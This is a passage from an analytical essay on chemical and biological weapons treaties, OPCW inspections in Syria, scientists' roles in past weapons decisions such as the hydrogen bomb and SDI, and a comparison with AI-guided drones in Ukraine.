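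| Albania | 16 | 2007 |
| South Korea | Several hundred, according to press reports | 2008 |
| India | About 1,000 | 2009 |
| Syria | About 1,300 | 2016, not counting later finds |
| Russia | About 40,000 | 2017 |
| Libya | About 25 of mustard agent and 1,400 of ingredients | 2017 |
| Iraq | Unknown; remnants in damaged bunkers | 2018 |
| United States | About 27,800 | July 2023 |

Russia and the United States held more than 90% of the OPCW's official total of 72,304 tonnes. Both missed the treaty's original 2007 deadline and the extended 2012 deadline.

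Some of this destruction would have happened without the CWC. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and any army would want to get rid of leaking shells. The treaty probably mattered more in Russia, which had little money in the 1990s and could have left its weapons in their depots. The United States and other governments helped pay for Russian destruction plants, and inspectors could tell them whether Russia was destroying what it had declared.

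The OPCW's total excludes weapons that states failed to declare. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found chemical weapons that he had not declared. Syria also kept back chemical weapons, on a larger scale.

### Syria joins under threat

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States prepared air strikes against the government of Bashar al-Assad. Syria joined the CWC on 14 September because of American and Russian pressure and to avert the strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). The UN Security Council then imposed an American-Russian plan that required Syria to declare and give up its arsenal, as described in Arms Control Today's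 *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*.

The threat of force got Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty provided the means of disarming it. In 2014, during the civil war, ships removed the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared, which bombing could not have done safely, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

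Assad kept using chemical weapons. His forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and chlorine killed people in Douma in 2018. The United States answered both attacks with air strikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Most documented attacks after 2013 used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin and easy to buy. The government may therefore have been able to kill fewer people with gas after losing most of its nerve agents.

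Inspectors knew Syria's declaration was false. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems inspectors had raised with Syria since 2014, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites used in three attacks in 2017 and its remaining weapons. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote. This was a mild penalty for a government that had gassed its own citizens, but stronger measures would have required action by the Security Council, where Russia was protecting Assad.

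Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Besides the 26 sites Syria declared, the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 of these and found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. At one place near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could examine them.

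That month, Syrian and OPCW teams found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to The National (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others should check its findings, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria then declared another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November, they identified more suspected equipment, according to Ibrahim's (2026) *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

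In July, the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had still not completed any of the steps demanded in 2020. The member states were rewarding the government for cooperating before it had met those demands, which is sensible if they want it to keep opening sites. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts Syria will ever produce a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes hit chemical weapons sites after Assad fell.

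The inspectors spent a decade documenting what Assad had left out of his declaration. When he fell, they had a list of sites and the legal right to visit them, but they could not enter those sites while he was in power. Iraq's biological program followed a similar course, except that no inspectorate existed, so the Security Council had to create one in 1991.

### Poisonings, battlefields and suspected programs

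Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons but not the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In March 2018, someone put a Novichok agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and OPCW laboratories later confirmed that the cause was a nerve agent of the same family.

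The OPCW could identify the poison in both cases but could not punish anyone. In 2019, the CWC's parties added Novichok agents to the treaty's strictest list, which obliges states to declare them. But a few grams are enough for a murder, and no routine inspection would find so little. The CWC is much better at hindering a state from building an arsenal for war than at stopping an intelligence service from poisoning someone.

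The CWC also bans tear gas as a method of warfare, a limit Meselson had failed to get from Kissinger during the Vietnam War. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, and the United States has accused Russia of using both tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. In 2025, it also accused the Sudanese army of using chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. Sudan told the CWC's parties in November 2026 that a national committee was looking into the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that African states left Sudan out of their latest line-up for the Executive Council.

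Erath (2026) writes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since the CWC opened for signature in 1993, despite a general view that they have little military utility. Some governments evidently still find them useful, mostly against people who cannot retaliate with chemical weapons. In October 2025, the OPCW's Director-General described the growing number of allegations as "of great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, OPCW, 2025).

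There are no inspectors' findings on biological weapons, so outsiders depend heavily on the US government's annual compliance reports. In April 2025, the US State Department (2025) raised concerns about China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, all parties to the BWC. It said North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), and reached a similar conclusion about Russia. It judged that Iran still intends to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the department also said China was carrying out research with potential military uses and had not disclosed enough about its past.

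According to Arms Control Today, a State Department report covering 2002 and 2003 named six states as having or seeking biological weapons: the same four, plus Cuba and Syria. The drop from six to four is hard to rely on, because the United States is judging its adversaries from secret evidence. Its accusation against Cuba was disputed even at the time, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over biological weapons that did not exist. The chemical findings are easier to test. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the State Department found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of the CWC. By then, the OPCW's own inspectors had already collected evidence against Syria.

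### Do treaties change states or sort them?

Most parties to the two treaties never had the weapons they gave up. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works, since governments that don't want a weapon are the most likely to join a ban on it. Jana von Stein's 2005 article *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* examined this problem in a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund make not to restrict certain payments. Much of the commitment's apparent effect disappeared once von Stein accounted for differences between the states that accepted it and those that did not.

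Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reached a more favourable result in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated each country's willingness to make treaty commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is better evidence than a count of members, but it does not fully solve the problem. A government that has privately decided against nuclear weapons may join the treaty for that reason, and its general attitude to treaties would not reveal the decision. The result also may not apply to the BWC, because the nuclear treaty has inspectors and offers its members help with civilian nuclear power.

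The study would be hard to repeat for chemical or biological weapons. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the CWC, which is far too few for a comparison. Biological programs have been rare and secret, so a researcher working in 1988 might well have wrongly recorded the Soviet Union as complying with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Harder to reverse

The American decisions of 1969 allow a small comparison between weapons programs with and without a treaty against production. Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the BWC made his decision a legal obligation. He kept the chemical arsenal, and although production stopped, no treaty prohibited restarting it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration sought new chemical weapons and got them after a long fight in Congress. It did not restart the biological program, although it publicly accused the Soviet Union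 of having one. Some of the difference may be because the armed forces wanted chemical weapons more than biological ones. But an official who proposed making anthrax bombs in 1985 would have had to argue for breaking or leaving the BWC, in addition to securing the money and votes that nerve gas required.

A treaty also binds a country's later governments. The OPCW told Syria's new leaders that every obligation Assad had accepted remained valid. Yeltsin inherited the Soviet Union's promises in the same way. In both countries, the new leaders had political reasons to break with the old regime, and the treaty listed what they had to declare and destroy.

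Both treaties also require their parties to ban the weapons at home. Developing biological weapons has been a crime in the United States since 1990, so a secret program would have to hide from prosecutors, and anyone who joined it would risk prison. A state that returned to chemical weapons would also have to replace the plants and stocks that inspectors had watched it destroy, and buy ingredients whose sale other governments control. A dictatorship can overcome these obstacles, as the Soviet Union and Syria did, because it controls its courts and can frighten its scientists into silence. The obstacles are much greater for a government that answers to a free press and independent judges.

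The treaties' effect also depends on whether governments keep funding inspections. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States, which helped fund the destruction of Russia's stockpile, has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, while inspectors in Syria still have dozens of suspected sites to visit.

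## Have scientists been a brake on weapons that governments wanted?

The 2015 letter said that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. Even if that is true today, it matters only if a profession's reluctance can stop a government that wants a weapon. The record is discouraging about both the reluctance and its effect. Chemists lobbied to keep gas weapons, and biologists founded several of the biological weapons programs. Physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb lost the argument within three months.

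### Chemists in favour of gas

Fritz Haber, a German chemist, worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which made modern fertiliser possible. In the First World War he worked on poison gas, and *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* calls him "a key driver" of the weaponisation of chlorine and phosgene. He recruited other talented scientists to help and supervised the chlorine attack near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. He still received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1919, despite protests from some scientists in the Allied countries.

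Unlike Haber, who could plead that his country was at war, the American Chemical Society campaigned for gas in peacetime. In August 1925, less than two months after governments signed the Geneva Protocol, more than a thousand members met in Los Angeles and passed resolutions condemning the treaty as a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They considered gas more humane than older weapons and worried that ratification would hinder defence research.

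The society joined a lobby led by General Amos Fries, the head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service. The lobby's other members, according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, were the chemical industry and veterans' groups, including the American Legion. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the Protocol in 1926, but a floor debate that December revealed so much opposition that the Senate never voted. The Senate returned the treaty to the president in 1947, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Geneva Protocol on CBW*.

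Chemists helped defeat the Geneva Protocol because they could say with authority that gas was humane, though senators probably cared more about the opposition of veterans, who had more votes and had been gassed themselves. The American Chemical Society, the largest professional body of American chemists, followed its government on this treaty. It changed its position only in September 1970, shortly after President Nixon asked the Senate to ratify the Protocol. The United States joined in 1975.

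### Biologists who founded programs

Cross and Carus write that influential scientific advisers played a "decisive role" in creating some of the biological weapons programs, often through networks of advisory committees. Most of the people they list, including Banting and Fildes, were respectable figures, and George Merck ran one of the largest American drug companies. Two of them, Basson in South Africa and Ishii in Japan, were military doctors, and Ishii's program experimented on prisoners.

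American scientific advisers saw germs as a potential new form of warfare. Cross and Carus think officials used poorly sourced reports of a German program to justify an American one, but that the reports did not really drive the decision. If so, the scientists' enthusiasm influenced the decision more than the German threat did.

A list of founders is biased because it includes only countries where a program began. An adviser who talked a government out of starting one might leave no trace beyond a memo in a closed archive. We therefore can't tell from the list whether biologists overall did more to encourage these weapons than to prevent them, but it does show that they weren't united against them.

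Scientists could also encourage a program without meaning to. Shortly after the Second World War, the American scientist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book on biological warfare. Former Soviet weapons scientists later said in interviews that these writings were the main reason their government strengthened its program in the 1950s (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Zilinskas gives two other likely reasons: captured Japanese research and news of the American, British and Canadian programs.

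### Ovchinnikov revives a failing program

By the late 1960s, the Soviet biological weapons program was doing badly, partly because its commanders preferred nuclear weapons. Soviet biology had also not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories of heredity Stalin and Khrushchev had backed, and few Soviet microbiologists understood modern genetics. One scientist who worked in the program recalled that the military command considered closing it.

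Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties, helped to save it. He had joined the Communist Party in 1962 and become a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He knew from contacts abroad that Western biologists were learning to transfer genes between organisms, and that his country was falling far behind.

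In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the Soviet Union should use the new methods to develop biological weapons. He is said to have modeled his letter on one from 1938 in which a physicist urged Stalin to build an atomic bomb. Several former colleagues told interviewers that he was not particularly interested in weapons and wanted money for biology and influence for himself. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

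Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal. The letter is known only at second hand, because Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described it, had heard about it from friends in the Academy. The official records remain secret, and most of the witnesses worked in laboratories, far below the people who made the decision. Zilinskas adds that the final word belonged to the military's General Staff, where General Yefim Smirnov had promoted biological weapons for decades. Ovchinnikov gave Smirnov's side a new argument when it was losing, but he probably did not impose the weapons on an unwilling army.

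*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, lists "a small coterie of scientists" at the top of the Academy among those who kept the program going, along with a military directorate and weapons industry officials.

The Soviet and American decisions came within about two years of each other, and scientists influenced both with technical advice. Meselson told Kissinger that germ weapons were too unpredictable to be worth keeping, while Ovchinnikov told the Politburo that genetic engineering would improve them. Scientists can use technical arguments to persuade a government to pursue a weapon as well as to give one up.

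### How few people a program needs

Suppose a country has 10,000 people with suitable training. Most biological programs had fewer than 100 staff, so a government could fill one if one trained person in a hundred were willing. Iraq's program, with about 500 people, would have needed one in twenty. The French army resumed its work in 1947 with 15 researchers, which would be one in 670. Some of the staff in the two larger programs were not scientists, so these figures overstate how much scientific support a government needs.

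The Soviet program was far too big to rely only on willing recruits. With only one suitable person in twenty willing to do the work, the government would have needed a pool of 1.3 million to fill 65,000 posts. It filled them partly by deceiving its staff about American intentions. Some of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed had found the security service's briefings crude but stayed in the program anyway.

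In the late 1930s, Stalin's secret police arrested many microbiologists, partly to obtain their expertise cheaply, and forced them to work in prison laboratories. One prisoner, N. A. Gaysky, had to help develop a tularemia vaccine for the Red Army. Some prisoners willingly kept working in the same institutions after their release.

The calculation wrongly treats scientists as interchangeable. If only five people in a country know how to dry anthrax spores properly and all five refuse, 9,995 other biologists will not quickly replace them. A boycott might also slow a program by leaving it with second-choice staff. But its organisers would have to persuade almost everyone with the scarce skill, because a government needs only a few of them.

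### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, then had to decide whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse an all-out effort.

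They gave a determined effort to build the Super "a better than even chance" of success within five years. They expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and saw no limit to its size except what an aircraft or ship could carry. They were less sure that it would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs did.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to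 build it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and asked for studies of new plants to make nuclear explosives. It also strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb strengthened by a small amount of hydrogen fuel. Like most advisers who hope to be heard, the members were offering the government other ways to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

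The Commission passed the advice to President Truman in a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, explaining that it could not make the final decision itself. The committee met again in early December, and no member wished to change the advice. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the Commission to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the five years the committee had estimated.

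*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later assessment of the declassified report, judges that the committee was basically right. But Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing on his loyalty, where a lawyer pressed him on whether he had opposed only a crash program. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he answered that the majority's statement "opposed the program." He also said the committee had told the Commission that its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

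Lee DuBridge was one of the five who signed the majority's statement with Oppenheimer. Twenty years later, as Nixon's science adviser, he questioned the value of American germ weapons, and the president gave them up. Both times the scientists argued that the United States already had weapons that could serve the same purpose. But in 1969 the defense secretary wanted to end the biological program, whereas the military had wanted the Super in 1949. An enemy with a better anthrax bomb also seemed much less frightening than one with the only hydrogen bomb.

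Physicists were also divided over the Super. Edward Teller had wanted to build it since the war and campaigned for it in Washington. In 1945, he told Fermi that if the weapon was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years. After Truman decided to go ahead, Fermi himself spent the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos working on the calculations.

### The Star Wars pledge

In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on ballistic-missile defences, some of them based in space. Critics called it Star Wars. In the spring of 1985, SDI's managers began recruiting university researchers and soon had about 3,000 inquiries. The managers called the response "immediate and overwhelming", which annoyed many physicists, who thought the idea behind SDI absurd.

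Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986). The total later reached about 6,700. Unlike the 1966 petition on chemical and biological weapons, the pledge committed its signatories to giving up a source of research funding.

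The organisers aimed to deprive SDI of both workers and scientific respectability. They wrote that SDI and its political acceptance depended "crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", as Physics Today reported in 1985. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, worried that Congress would take every grant application as an endorsement of Reagan's plan. Signatories also hoped to persuade Congress and the public to stop supporting the program, according to the text of the pledge published by the American Physical Society.

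The pledge was weak as a strike. The people best placed to refuse were professors of basic physics, and an SDI official, Simon Worden, pointed out that very little of the program was basic research. Engineers were less reluctant. Physics Today reported that the director of electrical engineering at Cornell, where the petition began, estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in contracts. Researchers at government and industrial laboratories circulated a critical letter to Congress instead of a pledge, because they had little say over who paid for their work and some would have had to resign to refuse it.

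Not all opponents of SDI opposed research on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. Yet 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, the work the pledge asked them to refuse.

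These figures show no sign that SDI ran short of staff. As more scientists signed the boycott, SDI and the rest of the Pentagon were funding a growing share of American physics research. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 1985 that he was not keen to fund even basic research by scientists who spoke out against the department's aims. Under such a policy, a boycott mostly changes which researchers get grants.

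### Money, studies and Congress

The pledge may have had more effect on SDI's reputation. According to *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, Philip Anderson, a Princeton physicist and Nobel laureate, said that an important aim of the pledge was to tell the public that scientists did not think SDI would work. Thousands of scientists had pledged against the program, while the organisers of a rival group found about 90 to support it. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that 57% of voters in an American Mathematical Society ballot refused to lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy".

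The American Physical Society appointed a panel with access to classified information to study directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams that SDI was meant to use against missiles. In April 1987, the panel reported that it would take at least another decade of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective. According to Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, the study called into question several of the program's fundamental assumptions.

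Congress cut the SDI request for fiscal year 1987 by 27%, from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, attributes the cuts of this period to the program's declining technical credibility, to which expert studies contributed, and to anger at the administration for reinterpreting a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But the physicists' report came out six months after the fiscal year began in October 1986, so it can have influenced only later budgets. The pledge came early enough to have influenced this one, but so did earlier studies and worries about the federal deficit. Even after the cut, SDI received more than it had the year before.

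It is therefore hard to divide the credit between the pledge and the technical work. I expect the panel's report was more useful than the pledge to a sceptical member of Congress, because the Pentagon could dismiss a boycott as politics more easily than a study by people who had seen its data.

Scientists had a clearer success against a narrower target, an American anti-satellite missile. In 1983 and 1984, science lobbyists helped persuade Congress to restrict tests of the missile. The administration tested it anyway on 13 September 1985, destroying an American satellite that was still sending back data on the sun. Congress then banned further tests against objects in space, and the Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988. Congress controlled the money, so the lobbyists did not need to convince the president or the Air Force.

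### Experts and the 1972 missile treaty

Scholars usually cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which SDI later threatened, as evidence of experts' influence. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build no more than two small defensive sites. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about cause and effect, and whom governments consult. This one included physicists, economists and strategists.

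These experts argued that two countries that leave themselves open to attack may be safer than two that try to defend themselves. If one side can shoot down missiles, the other will build more to get through, and in a crisis each may be tempted to strike first. Many American officers found this argument odd, and scientists had not always believed it. In the early 1950s, physicists on a study called Project Charles had concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly.

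Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, said he changed his mind about defence after directing the staff of a 1957 government study of civil and military defences. He came away convinced that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. According to Adler, the American government adopted such ideas as the basis for negotiations, and they also spread to the Soviet Union. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the suggestion that defending one's own people was dangerous in 1967, but his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five years later.

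Adler makes a good case that experts supplied the reasoning, but it is less clear that the two governments would have acted differently without it. Missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, American voters had objected to having them near their cities, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the United States would build better ones. Realists, who explain treaties by the balance of power, can account for most of this without the experts' influence. Adler himself says that the government selected the experts' ideas, and a government that wanted large defences could have selected Teller's ideas instead.

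Still, either side would have struggled to see a ban on missile defences as a gain without a theory that such defences were harmful. The experts changed what officials thought the weapon would do. They did not ask either country to give up its offensive missiles, which both continued to improve. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Withholding work and changing minds

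| Case | What scientists did | Did they think it would work? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Official advisers opposed it | Probably | Built it |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Advisers opposed them | Not reliably | Gave them up |
| Soviet germ weapons, about 1971 | An adviser promoted them | Yes, with new methods | Expanded the program |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Experts favoured limits | Not against a large attack | Limited them by treaty |
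| SDI, 1985–87 | Thousands refused funds; a panel published a critical study | Not for many years, if ever | Continued research with less money than it wanted |

In these cases, governments mostly followed scientists' technical estimates, whether or not the scientists approved of the weapon. The Super is the clearest example, because its opponents objected to it on moral grounds but told the government that it would probably work. However, five famous cases can't establish a rule. Officials also tend to welcome advice that suits them. Laird had his own reasons to agree with the critics of germ weapons, and members of Congress who wanted to save money had a reason to quote the critics of SDI.

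When scientists refuse to work on a weapon, a tactic AI researchers later tried too, fewer people are available to build it. A government that still wants the weapon can offer more money, hire people with fewer objections or, in a dictatorship, arrest biologists and force them to work. Technical advice affects whether the government wants the weapon at all, because a government that decides a weapon will not work stops looking for people to build it.

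The distinction is not absolute, because a refusal can also provide information. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the SDI boycott, describes its organisers as using both scientific and political arguments. Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, thought that a foolproof missile shield offended his colleagues' scientific judgment more than their morals. When thousands of physicists turn down money because they think a project is nonsense, a member of Congress may reasonably take that as evidence that it won't work. But Congress learns much less from a boycott of a weapon that everyone expects to work.

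Refusal can also hinder a government when very few people or firms can supply what it needs. The American chemical industry had once lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, but by 1990 it had suffered two decades of bad publicity over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam. That year, two companies refused to sell the Army an ingredient for its new binary nerve-gas shells, and production stalled. The refusal was never fully tested, because in June Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and the Army no longer needed the ingredient.

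## How does military AI compare with gas and germs?

Scientists succeeded mostly against weapons they could honestly call unreliable. AI researchers who oppose autonomous weapons can hardly say that in 2026, when Ukraine is buying AI guidance because it helps drones hit their targets. But governments have sometimes banned weapons that would have been somewhat useful to them, so the comparison can't rest on utility alone.

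### What made earlier bans hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and examines why some held. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban lasts if governments want it and can carry it out.

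Whether governments want a ban depends mainly on how useful the weapon is and how horrific it seems, and usefulness counts for more. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Horror matters most when the weapon adds little military advantage. Germany lost almost nothing by withdrawing its saw-toothed bayonet in the First World War, because an ordinary bayonet also kills. It withdrew the weapon after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one.

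Whether governments can carry out a ban depends partly on how many of them have to cooperate. Several Cold War nuclear treaties needed only two. A ban also needs a clear rule. Every soldier understands "no gas", but the rules for submarines and bombers allowed attacks on some targets and not on others, and they collapsed in wartime. Three entries in Scharre and Lamberth's list are treaties that regulated how armies could use a weapon without banning it; two failed and one had mixed results. Each government also needs a way to check whether the others are complying, through inspectors, satellites or spies.

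Scharre and Lamberth drew these criteria from case histories and judged each ban's success themselves. This risks circular reasoning, because a weapon tends to look less useful once armies have given it up. Utility and horror also affect each other. If Price and Tannenwald are right, gas was less useful in 1940 partly because its reputation had led armies to neglect it. The criteria are therefore better for finding where a new weapon differs from old ones than for predicting whether a ban will work.

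### Blinding lasers

The 2015 letter also cited the treaty on blinding lasers, which governments banned before any army had used them in war. Armies already had lasers for aiming and measuring distance, and Sweden and Switzerland worried that someone would build one to blind enemy soldiers. They proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a series of meetings and published a pamphlet comparing lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind joined the campaign.

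In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, which made the danger harder to dismiss. The Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled its program shortly before the negotiations. Governments adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, and 110 states had joined by July 2024, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law.

The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies can still use lasers to aim their weapons or temporarily dazzle soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth report that no army has fielded a blinding laser, although many could build one, and they credit this partly to the rule's narrow scope. Dazzling a soldier takes him out of the fight for a short time, and armies have many other weapons that can kill or permanently disable him.

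This history shows that governments can ban a weapon before they have seen what it does. It gives weaker support to the hope expressed in the letter that scientists' opinions matter, because two governments and the Red Cross led the campaign. It also doesn't show that governments will give up a weapon they need.

### What AI adds to a drone

Jamming is one of the main problems for drone pilots in Ukraine. Radio noise cuts the link to the drone, and the drone goes off course. With AI guidance, an onboard computer uses the drone's camera to follow the target and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot has lost contact. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for small quadcopters and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. The longer-range drones can also find their way without satellite navigation, which Russia jams or fakes. According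 to Euromaidan Press (2026), they compare the roads and rivers they see with stored satellite images.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, estimates in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times as likely to succeed. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target one time in five. An army would then need 500 drones to hit 100 vehicles, but only 125 to 167 with autonomous navigation.

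Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, or roughly €3,300 each (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). At that price, the 100 hits would cost about €1.7 million without the guidance and €0.4 million to €0.6 million with it, excluding the guidance itself. The guidance would be worth buying even if it doubled the price of every drone.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in September 2026, describes a trial of guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

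The ministry also said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that its forces used more than 70 AI systems to strike targets. It gave no absolute number of strikes, so the increase may have started from a low base. The larger figures cover all drones, with or without AI. Ukraine said it had hit more than a million targets with drones in 2026 (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, attributed 95% of battlefield strikes to drones (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

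These totals show that drones are useful, but not how many of the hits depended on AI. A government at war also has reasons to advertise its successes. The weapons it buys and uses are better evidence. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The Hornet is an exploding drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres that can detect, track and attack targets autonomously.

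Russia has been developing similar technology since 2023. On 2 December 2026, it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. That would make them autonomous weapons under almost any definition, though it doesn't prove that Russian forces use them that way. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

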